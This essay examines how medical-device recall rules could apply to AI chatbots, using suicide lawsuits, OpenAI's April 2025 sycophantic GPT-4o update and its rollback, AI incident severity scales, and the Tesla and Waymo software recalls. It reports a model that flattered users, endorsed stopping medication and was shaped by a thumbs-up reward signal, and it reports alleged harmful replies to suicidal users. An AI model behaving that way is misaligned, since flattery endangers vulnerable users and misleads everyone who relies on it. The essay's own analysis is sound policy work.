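Both sides in the Raine case rely on the same conversation log, which shows that a log can settle some questions but not others. A complete log can establish what the user wrote, what the chatbot replied and when. The company's internal records can show which version of the model was running, whether a filter flagged the messages and whether anyone acted on the flag. Together, these records are better evidence than investigators had for most of the feeding-tube injuries.

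Investigators can also repeat a chatbot conversation in a way that they can't repeat a patient's treatment. If the developer has kept the old weights, instructions and filters, they can run the conversation a thousand times and count how often the dangerous answer comes back. An answer that appears 300 times suggests a fault in the system, whereas one that appears once may have been chance. Because the test shows how the product behaves, it can help a regulator decide whether to correct it even if the chatbot didn't cause the user's death.

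A chat log can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot. Someone already planning suicide may confide in a chatbot because it is available at night, and the log will then be full of suicidal talk whether or not the replies made any difference. The log also leaves out conversations with friends, doctors and other chatbots, and anything the user didn't type. It may be incomplete because users can delete chats. The company usually holds the only full copy, and Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI refused to hand over the son's complete chat history.

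The evidence that a chatbot caused harm is stronger when a user first mentions suicide after weeks of the bot encouraging despair than when the user raises it in the first message. It is stronger still when messages show the user changing a plan because of a reply. But even a very damaging transcript is evidence about one person, and the families' lawyers choose which lawsuits to bring. They will naturally pick those with the worst transcripts, and nobody sues over a conversation that talked a user out of suicide. MAUDE was selective in a similar way, since it collected the insertions that went wrong.

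### The deaths to expect if a chatbot has no effect

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The World Health Organization's estimate of the global suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at that rate and the product had no effect on them at all, the number of deaths in a year would be

1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000.

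That is more than 2,000 deaths a week. Since these are weekly users, most of those who died would have used ChatGPT shortly beforehand. Some would have talked to it about suicide, and a few of those conversations would look terrible to a grieving family. The figure is only an illustration, because ChatGPT's users aren't a random sample of the world, some people have more than one account, and suicide rates differ greatly by age, sex and country. But any reasonable adjustment would still leave tens of thousands of deaths a year. So a list of users who died, however long, can't by itself show that the chatbot is dangerous.

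It can't show that the chatbot is safe, either. If the chatbot raised every user's risk by 10 percent, it would cause 10,800 additional deaths a year, but the total would be the same as if it had no effect and its users' normal rate were 9.9 per 100,000 instead of 9. Nobody knows the normal rate for these users precisely enough to distinguish the two cases. A protective effect of the same size would be equally hard to detect.

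A harm of this kind would also be very hard to prove in court. The relative risk, R, is the risk among people exposed to a product divided by the risk they would otherwise have had. If nothing else is known about the individual cases, the probability that the exposure caused any one death is (R − 1) ÷ R. For a 10 percent increase in risk, R is 1.1, so the probability is about 9 percent. It exceeds one half only when the exposure more than doubles the risk. A civil court generally asks whether the product more likely than not contributed to the death. On statistics alone, every family in this example could lose, although the product had killed 10,800 people. The logs matter so much in the lawsuits because a transcript can change the probability for a particular person.

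A regulator has less need to determine whether a system caused each reported harm. The Cortrak recall went ahead without proof that the device had caused every reported death. There would be a similar case for correcting a chatbot that reliably gives dangerous answers to suicidal users, and the death count would be supporting evidence at most.

Reporting every worrying conversation wouldn't solve the problem. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that share still holds, 1.8 million people have such conversations each week, while the FDA receives two to four million device reports a year. Even if every user who died by suicide in a given week had one of these conversations that week, more than 800 people would have had one for each person who died. A regulator would learn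 more from thorough investigations of a few deaths, combined with totals for all users.

### Comparisons that could detect an effect

Comparing people who use a chatbot with people who don't is a poor way to tell whether it caused harm. Lonely or depressed people may turn to chatbots more often, so users could have a higher suicide rate even if the chatbot helped them. Researchers can adjust for age, sex and a history of mental illness, but unrecorded crises could still bias the comparison.

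Researchers could instead use a case-crossover study, which would compare the chatbot use of people who died in their last week of life with their own use in earlier weeks. This removes the influence of anything that stayed the same, such as childhood trauma or a long-standing illness. But the crisis itself may have driven the person to the chatbot, so a rise in use just before death wouldn't show whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

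Changes that a company makes for its own reasons are more useful. When Character.AI barred minors from its companions, it cut off users just under 18 but not those just over 18, who are otherwise much alike. If the companions were doing serious harm, deaths should have fallen among the younger group relative to the older one. But with a million users in each group and 9 deaths per 100,000, each group would have about 90 deaths a year. Chance alone would often produce a difference of 13 or more, so only a large effect would be detectable.

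A randomised trial is the surest way to separate a chatbot's effects from its users' existing troubles. The developer would randomly assign users to two versions of the system, for instance one with a new way of handling suicidal messages and one without. Random assignment would spread lonely, ill and untroubled people evenly between the groups. The trial would need about 260,000 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the suicide rate over a year, at the usual standard of statistical significance. It would need about 18 million in each to detect a 10 percent increase. The largest chatbot companies could run a trial of that size, although no hospital could.

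Deliberately leaving people with a version that may be dangerous would be hard to defend. A more acceptable design would give everyone the correction but randomise the order in which they get it. If half the users waited a month, detecting a 10 percent fall in suicides would require about 200 million people in each group. If the correction did work that well, the month's delay would mean about 150 deaths that it could have prevented. That is a strong reason not to delay the correction for the sake of the study, but if the company needs a month to release it anyway, randomising the order adds no delay.

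Smaller trials could measure outcomes more common than death, such as emergency visits or suicidal thoughts reported in a follow-up survey. These would give an answer sooner, but a chatbot version that reduces suicidal talk doesn't necessarily reduce suicide, because users may learn not to mention suicidal thoughts. Unlike the Cortrak researchers, who had records of deaths but no count of insertions, chatbot companies can count every conversation. They lack death records, so somebody would have to match user accounts with official ones. An independent research body could do the matching so that the company never received the medical data and the government never received the chats.

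## What counts as a defect, and how serious it is

An FDA recall corrects a violation of the law, and a product can hurt people without violating any law. FDA's *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016) acknowledges that every device carries some risk even when nothing is wrong with it. Strong evidence that a chatbot harmed someone therefore wouldn't by itself justify a recall. A regulator also needs a standard that the product has failed to meet and a way to rate how serious the failure is. Both are harder to find for a chatbot than for a feeding-tube monitor.

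### Repairs and improvements

In its 2014 guidance on recalls and enhancements, the FDA told device companies that a better version of a product doesn't put the old one in violation. Companies had worried that improving a product would make the units they had already sold look defective. A change to a device in use is a recall if it corrects a violation, such as a failure to perform as the maker represented, and an enhancement if it improves a device that was already lawful.

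The guidance illustrates this with a blood test whose maker claims 95 percent sensitivity, meaning that it detects a substance in 95 of every 100 samples that contain it. If the company finds two years after launch that sensitivity has dropped to 90 percent, and modifies the tests in the field to bring them back to 95, the change is a recall. If the test still performs at 95 percent and the company raises it to 98, the change is an enhancement. The size of the improvement doesn't affect the classification. In this example, the enhancement reduces missed samples by a larger proportion (from five in a hundred to two) than the recall does (from ten to five).

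A second pair of examples involves two updates to the software that displays drug-delivery settings on an infusion pump. The updates might look much the same to the hospital that installs them. Enlarging the display because users asked for it is an enhancement, but fixing a pump that has been failing to show the settings as represented is a recall.

Injuries can also affect whether replacing a part counts as a recall. In a third pair of examples, surgeons find the hand piece of an electric cutting tool awkward to use. The company may replace it as an enhancement if the awkwardness doesn't alter the risk or break any rule. The replacement is a recall if the awkwardness has contributed to serious injuries and the hand piece isn't performing as represented.

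A company can recognise a failure even if it never promised a numerical level of performance. According to the guidance, a rise in the overall failure rate, a rise in one type of failure, or a new type of failure may each suggest that a device isn't performing as represented. False or misleading labelling is also a violation, and "labelling" includes brochures and the maker's web pages. The Cortrak recall fits the labelling part of the test best. Avanos withdrew its claim about the device's performance but didn't change how the device performed.

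The FDA is more lenient with routine security fixes. Its *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) treats most of them as enhancements that companies needn't report, and reserves reporting for the few that address a possible risk to health. The same approach would be a sensible starting point for AI filters. Developers adjust these filters constantly as users find ways around them, and without such an exemption a regulator would receive a recall report each time a developer blocked another phrase.

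### What a general-purpose model promises

The blood test's maker gave a number for how it should perform, so a shortfall is easy to identify. The maker of a general-purpose model makes many claims about it in many places, but few are specific enough to show that the model has failed to meet them.

Advertising is the most public source for a product's intended purpose, and usually the vaguest. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI described ChatGPT's purpose as helping users "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". Almost any answer does one of those things. An advertisement for a particular use, such as checking contracts or tutoring children in algebra, gives a regulator much more to test.

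Usage policies mainly list what customers may not do. In 2021, for instance, OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Such a rule resembles the part of a medical device's label that lists patients who shouldn't receive the device. It can show that a use was outside what the company offered, but it gives little guidance on how well the model should perform within those limits.

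System cards, the documents in which developers report their safety tests of a new model, are the closest equivalent to the blood test's 95 percent. Suppose a model handled 95 percent of test conversations about self-harm safely, according to its card, but only 90 percent after an update. A regulator could detect the drop by running the same test. But the company may reply that the card reported a result from one day and was not a promise about later versions. OpenAI publishes cards for big launches, but most changes to a model are smaller.

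The fourth candidate is a behaviour specification, a published account of how a developer wants its models to act. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes the instruction "don't be sycophantic" from OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, along with a passage saying that the assistant exists to help users rather than flatter them or always agree. This covers conduct that a test score might leave out. But the specification gives no rate at which flattery becomes a violation, and one flattering answer in a million can't be a violation, while constant flattery of every user surely is. OpenAI also describes the document as what it is aiming for, which is weaker than a description of what users will get.

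The strongest standard would combine a specification that describes the intended behaviour with a system card that shows how often the model falls short of it, on a test that outsiders can repeat. European regulators are moving towards a similar standard. Under draft guidance that DLA Piper (2025) summarises, an AI system malfunctions if it doesn't perform as intended or fails to reach the performance levels in its provider's technical documentation.

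Any test that relies on a company's own statements gives companies a reason to say less. A defect would be harder to show in a model whose developer had published no specification than in one from OpenAI, which has published one. Device law limits this problem by requiring adequate directions for use, so a maker can't avoid the test by leaving the label blank. An AI law would need a similar minimum, and would have to settle whether a general disclaimer is enough. ChatGPT carried a warning that it "can make mistakes", which is true of every model and doesn't help users predict which mistakes it will make.

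### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon found that it praised nearly everything they told it. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the chatbot said the idea "has potential".

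According to Georgetown Law, users reported that ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. When someone claimed to have stopped theirs and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and that this could raise mental health concerns.

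The problem came from how OpenAI trains its models. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with changes to memory and fresher data, had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

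OpenAI also tested the combined update, known internally as HH. Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those that could hold up a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users liked it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that they were more likely to come back each day.

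The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone did notice a problem when they tried HH. They said it felt off, and some of them set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users' reactions were positive, and later said this was "the wrong call". Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The tests hadn't stopped the release of HH, but complaints from the public led OpenAI to decide by Sunday 27 April to withdraw it. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the flattery at once. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quotes a Tuesday post from Altman saying that free users already had the old version back and paying users would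 have it later that day.

The old version, GG, dated from late March and also had the fault. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, on 29 April, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, on 2 May, it described the training and testing in detail and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking future releases. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle.

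### Whether the rollback was a recall

ChatGPT isn't a medical device, so the FDA had no part in the events of April. But most of the FDA's definitions would fit those events surprisingly well if a law applied them to chatbots.

Restoring the earlier version was a correction because it modified the product without physically moving it. The system prompt change on Sunday night, which adjusted the AI system but not the model's weights, was also a correction.

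The rollback wasn't a stock recovery, though OpenAI might argue that it was because the model had never left its servers. That argument would exempt every hosted model. The full definition in eCFR also requires that the firm has released no part of the lot for sale or use, and hundreds of millions of people had access to HH. If OpenAI had listened to its tone team and dropped HH before anyone outside the company used it, that would have been a stock recovery rather than a recall. The A/B test falls between these two cases, because the FDA doesn't treat devices in an authorised clinical study as marketed, but people in an ordinary A/B test haven't enrolled in a study.

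Intending the update as an improvement would not help OpenAI either. At a webinar on the guidance, a company representative asked what happens if an enhancement later causes problems in the field. Ron Brown of the FDA (2014) answered that the firm then has a violative device on the market and must make a new decision about whether to recall it.

The hardest step is deciding whether HH was violative. The argument that it was violative rests on the Model Spec's instruction not to be sycophantic and on OpenAI's own statement that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. A marked rise in one type of failure is the kind of evidence the guidance mentions. But nobody outside OpenAI can say how large the rise was, because there is no published figure for GPT-4o's flattery before or after 25 April, as there is for the blood test's fall from 95 to 90. A defender could also compare HH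 with the awkward hand piece and argue that an irritating manner is a matter of taste.

That defence fails once the model praises people for stopping their medication. The model then resembles the hand piece that contributed to injuries, although its link to injuries is less certain. If the law treated a published specification as labelling, HH probably violated that specification. If the law treated the Model Spec as an aspiration, the regulator would have to rely on Altman's claim about an improved personality, which is a much weaker basis for finding a defect.

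The violation also has to be serious enough for legal action. If it is minor, the company's action is a market withdrawal. A representative of AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, asked at the webinar how to tell when a violation is minor, and Brown couldn't give a definition. The risk to health would probably keep HH out of that category.

So the rollback would most likely have been a recall, but an incomplete one, because GG had some of the same fault as HH. A regulator that accepted the case against HH would have to ask why GG was an acceptable replacement. OpenAI compared against the previous version, and a product can pass that test and still fall short of what its maker promised. OpenAI didn't replace GPT-4o as the default model until August, when it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

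### Choosing a class for it

Class III doesn't fit, because OpenAI itself connected the behaviour with mental health and risky actions. The choice between Class I and Class II depends mainly on whether the probability of serious harm was reasonable or remote.

The case for Class II starts with the typical user, who received some undeserved praise and came to no harm. HH was also available to everyone for only about four days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died, but those cases can't all have involved HH. The flattery that worried them continued through the spring and summer, mostly in other versions. Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before HH was released.

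The case for Class I starts with the users in most danger. The rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification* requires the FDA to consider how serious the hazard is for "the populations at risk". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5 to 15 percent of people may be prone to delusional thinking. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so that would be 25 to 75 million people if the same range applies to its users. Most of them would never have come to serious harm, but a warm endorsement from ChatGPT could be very dangerous for someone with a psychotic illness who was looking for permission to stop treatment.

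Class II is the better classification on the public evidence. That would change if OpenAI's logs showed that HH had regularly encouraged people in a crisis to do something dangerous, which only OpenAI can check. Georgetown Law also asks how the company told affected users what had happened to their conversations. A device maker would normally have to write to affected users, whatever the recall's class. The classification would have come too late to guide anyone, because at the FDA's average pace for Class I recalls in 2024, the regulator would have announced it in mid-June, about six weeks after HH was gone.

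### Remote for each user, frequent in total

Better evidence would remove only some of the uncertainty over GPT-4o. The recall classes are defined by the chance of harm, but the definitions don't specify whether that means the chance for each user or the chance that any user is harmed. For a product with a billion users, those two chances can be very different.

Take a fault that gives each user a one in ten million chance of serious harm in any week. With ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the expected number of cases is

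1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 120 a week,

or about 6,200 a year. Each user's risk over the whole year is still only about one in 190,000. "Remote" is a fair word for that, so the fault belongs in Class II. The Cortrak 2, a Class I recall, had 83 reported injuries and deaths in about seven years, or roughly a dozen a year.

Reading the classes the other way doesn't help. Suppose the regulator asks whether the product is likely to seriously harm anybody at all. If N people each run a small, independent chance p of harm, the probability that at least one of them comes to harm is about

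1 − e^(−Np).

The chance that at least one user is seriously hurt in a given week passes one half once Np is greater than 0.69, where N is the number of users and p is each user's weekly chance of serious harm. With 1.2 billion users, p only has to be above one in 1.7 billion. Almost any fault that can seriously hurt someone would then be in Class I, so the public would learn nothing from the classification.

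The FDA doesn't seem to apply either reading strictly. Its rule on mandatory recalls defines "reasonable probability" as "more likely than not", but in the pooled studies of the Cortrak, only about one insertion in 5,700 led to a collapsed lung. Perhaps the agency started from a patient whose tube was already in the lung and whose nurse trusted the old label. Serious harm to that patient was quite likely. The same approach would put HH in Class I if the regulator started from a user in a psychotic episode whom the chatbot had told to stop treatment, without considering how rarely that happened.

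Although the class definitions leave out the number of people exposed, the FDA's 2016 guidance on benefits and risks includes the total number of patients exposed in the likelihood of risk, along with the chance that the device has a problem and the chance that a patient comes to harm. The guidance lists the duration of exposure as a separate factor. The agency may use these factors when it evaluates a recall or decides whether to take enforcement action. The difference between the two approaches seldom matters much for devices, because if a hospital product with 721 units kept injuring 120 people a week, the danger to each patient would soon be obvious.

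### Scales for AI incidents

Researchers have published several severity scales for AI, and most count total harm. The scale from MIT FutureTech, a research group, has five levels. For physical harm, level 2 ("minor") covers injuries, including severe ones, but no deaths. Level 3 ("substantial") covers 1 to 99 casualties, level 4 ("severe") covers up to a million, and level 5 ("catastrophic") covers anything above that. The scale also covers nine other categories of harm, including financial loss and privacy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used it to estimate how much harm 24 types of AI risk might do by 2030.

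If the 120 weekly cases were deaths, they would reach level 4 in the first week. If they were all severe injuries, they would apparently stay at level 2 indefinitely, because the number of people injured makes no difference at that level. Level 4 is also too broad for setting priorities, because it covers both 100 deaths and 900,000.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has six severity levels, with examples ranging from a bad multi-car crash to a third world war. The first level ends at 21 deaths, and each later limit is the previous limit multiplied by the next number in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Before rounding, the second level therefore ends at 21 × 34 = 714 deaths and the third at 714 × 55 = 39,270. On this scale, 120 deaths would be at level 2 and a year's total of 6,200 at level 3. The same fault moves up a level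 if the regulator waits, so a usable scale has to specify the period over which deaths are counted.

A more basic problem with scales that rate one incident at a time is that they can miss diffuse harm that builds up over many events. This is a stated limitation of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which has 13 categories of harm, including psychological harm, and uses a language model to rate reports in a public database. If anyone reported the 120 cases, the tracker would record them as 120 separate incidents.

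Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for this weakness by testing ten real incidents against eight criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. The incidents included psychological harm to chatbot users and the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with xAI's chatbot Grok, at about 6,700 images an hour. No single conversation or image was serious enough to meet the test. Both cases passed only after the researchers grouped events with a common cause and rated the group. Even then, they report, neither case reached level 4 in any category on the written scale, although each reached level 3 in several. The decision to escalate them therefore seems to have depended more on judgment than on the scale.

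The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act offers a precedent for grouping, since it requires banks and other financial firms to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause. Its criteria for seriousness include whether an incident affects more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, or reaches two or more EU countries. The April update would have met all of these criteria but not California's threshold, which applies to single incidents.

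### Counting both the odds and the people

A recall scale for AI could rate a fault on two measures and use the higher rating. The first is the probability that the fault will seriously harm a person who uses the product for a week. The second is the number of people it is expected to seriously harm in that week, which is the first measure multiplied by the number of users. For example, the top class might begin at a weekly risk of one in 10,000 per user, or at 100 expected cases a week.

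| Product | Weekly users | Weekly risk of serious harm per user | Expected cases a week | Reason for the top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small companion app | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Risk to each user |
| General chatbot | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million | 120 | Number of cases |
| Homework helper | 5 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | None |

The companion app has to be in the top class even though it harms fewer people, because each of its users is in real danger and would want to know. A scale that counted only the number of people harmed would let small companies sell very dangerous products. The thresholds are arbitrary, and a legislature would have to choose them, as California chose 50 casualties. Only cases that wouldn't have happened without the fault should count.

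For a vulnerable group, the regulator could repeat the first calculation using that group's own risk. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar severity rating, which rises when the people affected are children or have a condition such as psychosis. Companies already collect some of the necessary data. A separate rating would have helped with HH, where the few people in danger are hard to see in an average over 500 million.

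Some harms have no clear beginning. A chatbot that slightly worsens the delusions of a few thousand users every week produces no single incident to rate. Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions" and suggest treating them as banks treat fraud, which never stops but has a normal level. The company would measure the harm continuously and report a spike, a sustained rise or the crossing of a fixed limit. If OpenAI had tracked sycophancy this way, the last week of April 2025 would probably have stood out. The fixed limit is essential because a product that harmed a steady 120 people a week from launch would never show a rise.

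Nobody can set such limits yet, because developers define psychological harm differently and publish only occasional snapshots. A regulator can't compare one company's figures with another's or tell which weekly figures are normal. Until developers agree on what to count, each company in effect chooses its own baseline.

A high rating also shouldn't decide the remedy. Cars and common medicines would score badly on a count of total harm, but few people want to ban them. The FDA weighs benefits separately. Its 2016 guidance describes a coated implant that cut the risk of blood clots by more than 80 percent but malfunctioned more often than expected. Hundreds of operations would have been cancelled if the implant had been taken off the market, so the maker proposed to warn surgeons and keep supplying it. A general chatbot with 120 serious cases a week would likewise need urgent correction, but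 not necessarily withdrawal.

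## What recalls of medical AI and connected cars show

Companies in the United States already recall medical devices and cars that use AI. Many of the remedies are software updates, so these recalls are closer to correcting a chatbot than the Cortrak recall was. Researchers have counted the medical recalls. For cars, the regulator publishes detailed reports and has later checked whether some of the fixes worked.

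### Counting recalls of AI medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, by Lee, Kramer and colleagues (JAMA Health Forum, August 2025), searched the FDA's recall database as of November 2024 for the 950 AI devices the agency had cleared. It found that 60 of them, or 6.3 percent, had been recalled, with 182 recall events in total. An event is one recall paired with one device, so a fault that four products share counts four times, and the number of separate faults is probably well below 182.

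The most common cause manufacturers reported was diagnostic or measurement error, with 109 events covering about 935,000 units. Another 44 events involved devices that slowed down or stopped working.

About 43 percent of the events (79) happened within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that reached the market by the same route. Some of that could be because many AI devices hadn't been on sale long enough to have a late recall. The FDA approved 18 of them in 2016 and 235 in 2024, according to Kim. But the early concentration still looks real in the study's estimates of how long devices go without a recall, which allow for time on the market. An estimated 96.6 percent had no recall in their first year, and 91.8 percent had none in five years. So about two fifths of the devices with a first recall within five years had it in the first year, compared with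 the one fifth that an even spread would give.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the FDA's public summary of each device reported any clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or their data. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7). Few devices had recalls, so this is close to 2.8 times the risk. They adjusted for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. They suggest requiring tests on patients before sale, or granting temporary clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data.

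That would be a sensible reform, but the study doesn't prove that validation prevents recalls. A summary can leave out testing the company did. The study also doesn't adjust for the number of units in use, and a device used in a thousand hospitals has far more people to notice its faults than one used in ten.

The same problem affects the study's other main result. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recall events and almost 99 percent of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that they sell more units and employ more people to look for faults. But greater vigilance doesn't explain why 78 percent of recalled devices from established public companies and 97 percent of those from smaller public ones had no reported validation, compared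 with 40 percent for private companies.

A recall count therefore reflects both how dangerous a device is and how closely people monitor it. A device with no recalls may be safe, or nobody may be checking it. The study also had to exclude software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so a company that quietly patches a fault has fewer recalls counted against it than one that reports the same patch as a recall.

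### What went wrong in the recalled devices

Chen, Teng and colleagues examined the root causes of recalls in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (JMIR Medical Informatics, July 2025). Their review covers 878 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1997 and March 2024. It found 162 recalls, fewer than the other study because it used a different list and counting method.

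| Root cause | AI devices | Software-related devices | All devices cleared by the same route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 42% | 32% | 7% |
| All software causes | 46% | 39% | 9% |
| Still under investigation by the company | 23% | 6% | 9% |
| Total recalls | 162 | 9,639 | 43,100 |

The contrast with devices in general is large but unsurprising, since some devices, such as bandages, contain no software. AI devices look fairly similar to other software-related devices. Companies attributed only seven of the 162 recalls to changes in software, so updates weren't a major recorded cause. They attributed two to use error and two to labelling, the kinds of problem behind the Cortrak recall.

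These categories don't show how often the AI itself was at fault. "Software design" could mean a badly trained network or a bug in the program that displays its answer. The company reports the root cause, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the public databases contain little detail about software faults. They also argue that AI devices need special monitoring because the devices keep learning after sale. The recall counts don't test that argument, and Kim's point about locked models contradicts it.

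### Approving a model's changes in advance

A device maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a significant change to a device. Kim calls the conflict between this requirement and software updates "the update problem". The FDA addresses it by approving some updates in advance under a predetermined change control plan.

In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the lowest acceptable rate of detection. Offering the program for a different disease would fall outside the plan and need its own review.

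The FDA set out its approach in 2019, and Congress wrote these plans into device law in December 2022. The FDA published guiding principles with the Canadian and British regulators in 2023. At the end of 2024, it finalised its guidance for AI devices, which TechTarget describes as non-binding. Any maker of an AI device can now use one of these plans, and a company without one can still apply for each change separately.

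An update can be a recall even if the company's plan lets it release the update without asking permission. If the brain-scan program had been missing bleeds that its maker said it would detect, releasing a retrained version to fix that would still be a recall.

Kim, who distrusts the FDA's monitoring, sees the plans as part of a move from preventing faults to correcting them after release. Kim cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software killed patients in the 1980s. Its maker had reused code from an earlier machine without fully checking that it suited the new one. A good plan guards against such mistakes by requiring a test after every change. But the FDA agrees to the test before anyone has built the new version, so the test may miss a fault that nobody expected.

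### How a software update becomes a vehicle recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) supervises US vehicle recalls. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must file a report with NHTSA within five working days. It then has 60 days to notify owners, and it must repair the defect free of charge. These duties apply however the repair is delivered, so fixing a safety defect with a software update that cars download still counts as a recall.

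The manufacturer also reports every quarter on how many vehicles it has repaired. If NHTSA doubts that the repair works, it can open a recall query, which is an investigation of the recall itself.

NHTSA doesn't turn every complaint into a recall. In July 2026 it closed a four-year-old investigation into 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking because the demonstrated hazard was low (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot did lead to a recall.

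### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. The driver still has to watch the road the whole time. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after cars using it hit vehicles at emergency scenes.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that by August 2023, investigators had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. They set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot wasn't fully on or was irrelevant, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla had hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Thirteen of these 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

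Video and data logs gave NHTSA much better evidence than the feeding-tube reports contained. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out when an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of these, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those 59, for ten seconds or more. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

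These drivers had satisfied Tesla's own checks on whether they were paying attention, and NHTSA concluded that the checks were too weak. It found that Tesla was unusual among companies with similar systems in pairing weak checks with a system that drivers could use in a wide range of conditions. Autopilot also switched off its steering when a driver tried to adjust the wheel, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA criticised the name "Autopilot" as well, because it suggests that the driver isn't in control. The Cortrak's old label had encouraged users to trust the machine in a similar way.

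Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings, but on 12 December 2023 the company filed a recall of every car with any version of Autopilot. In its defect report, Tesla conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was an over-the-air update that added warnings and set stricter requirements for driver attention.

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the original investigation because of the recall, and opened a recall query the same day. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA listed 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. NHTSA's engineers had also tested the warnings with the camera covered, and found no difference between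 the old and new software in when the warnings began. Tesla had since adjusted the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks, so NHTSA had to establish whether the cars still had the remedy Tesla had promised.

The 20 crashes don't prove that the update failed, since even a good remedy wouldn't prevent every crash. A crash rate would be more informative, but Tesla's data are incomplete. Tesla mostly receives automatic crash data when an airbag or similar protection deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police report. The covered-camera test is stronger evidence because it compares the two versions directly, though only under one condition.

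The update spread quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 98.1 percent of the 2,031,220 recalled cars by January 2025 and 98.8 percent a year later, leaving about 24,000 without it. These figures measure how many cars received the update, not whether it worked.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which like Google belongs to Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It owns all its cars, so it can update every one without asking a customer. It had already recalled its software in 2024 and 2025 after its cars hit a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains.

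In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car in Georgia had passed a stopped school bus whose red lights were flashing. NHTSA started with only this incident, but because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, it reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them move when they were holding up a bus. The release changed how they predicted other road users' behavior. Together, these caused the software to treat a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, so the car drove on. The changes that made GPT-4o flatter users had likewise looked fine separately.

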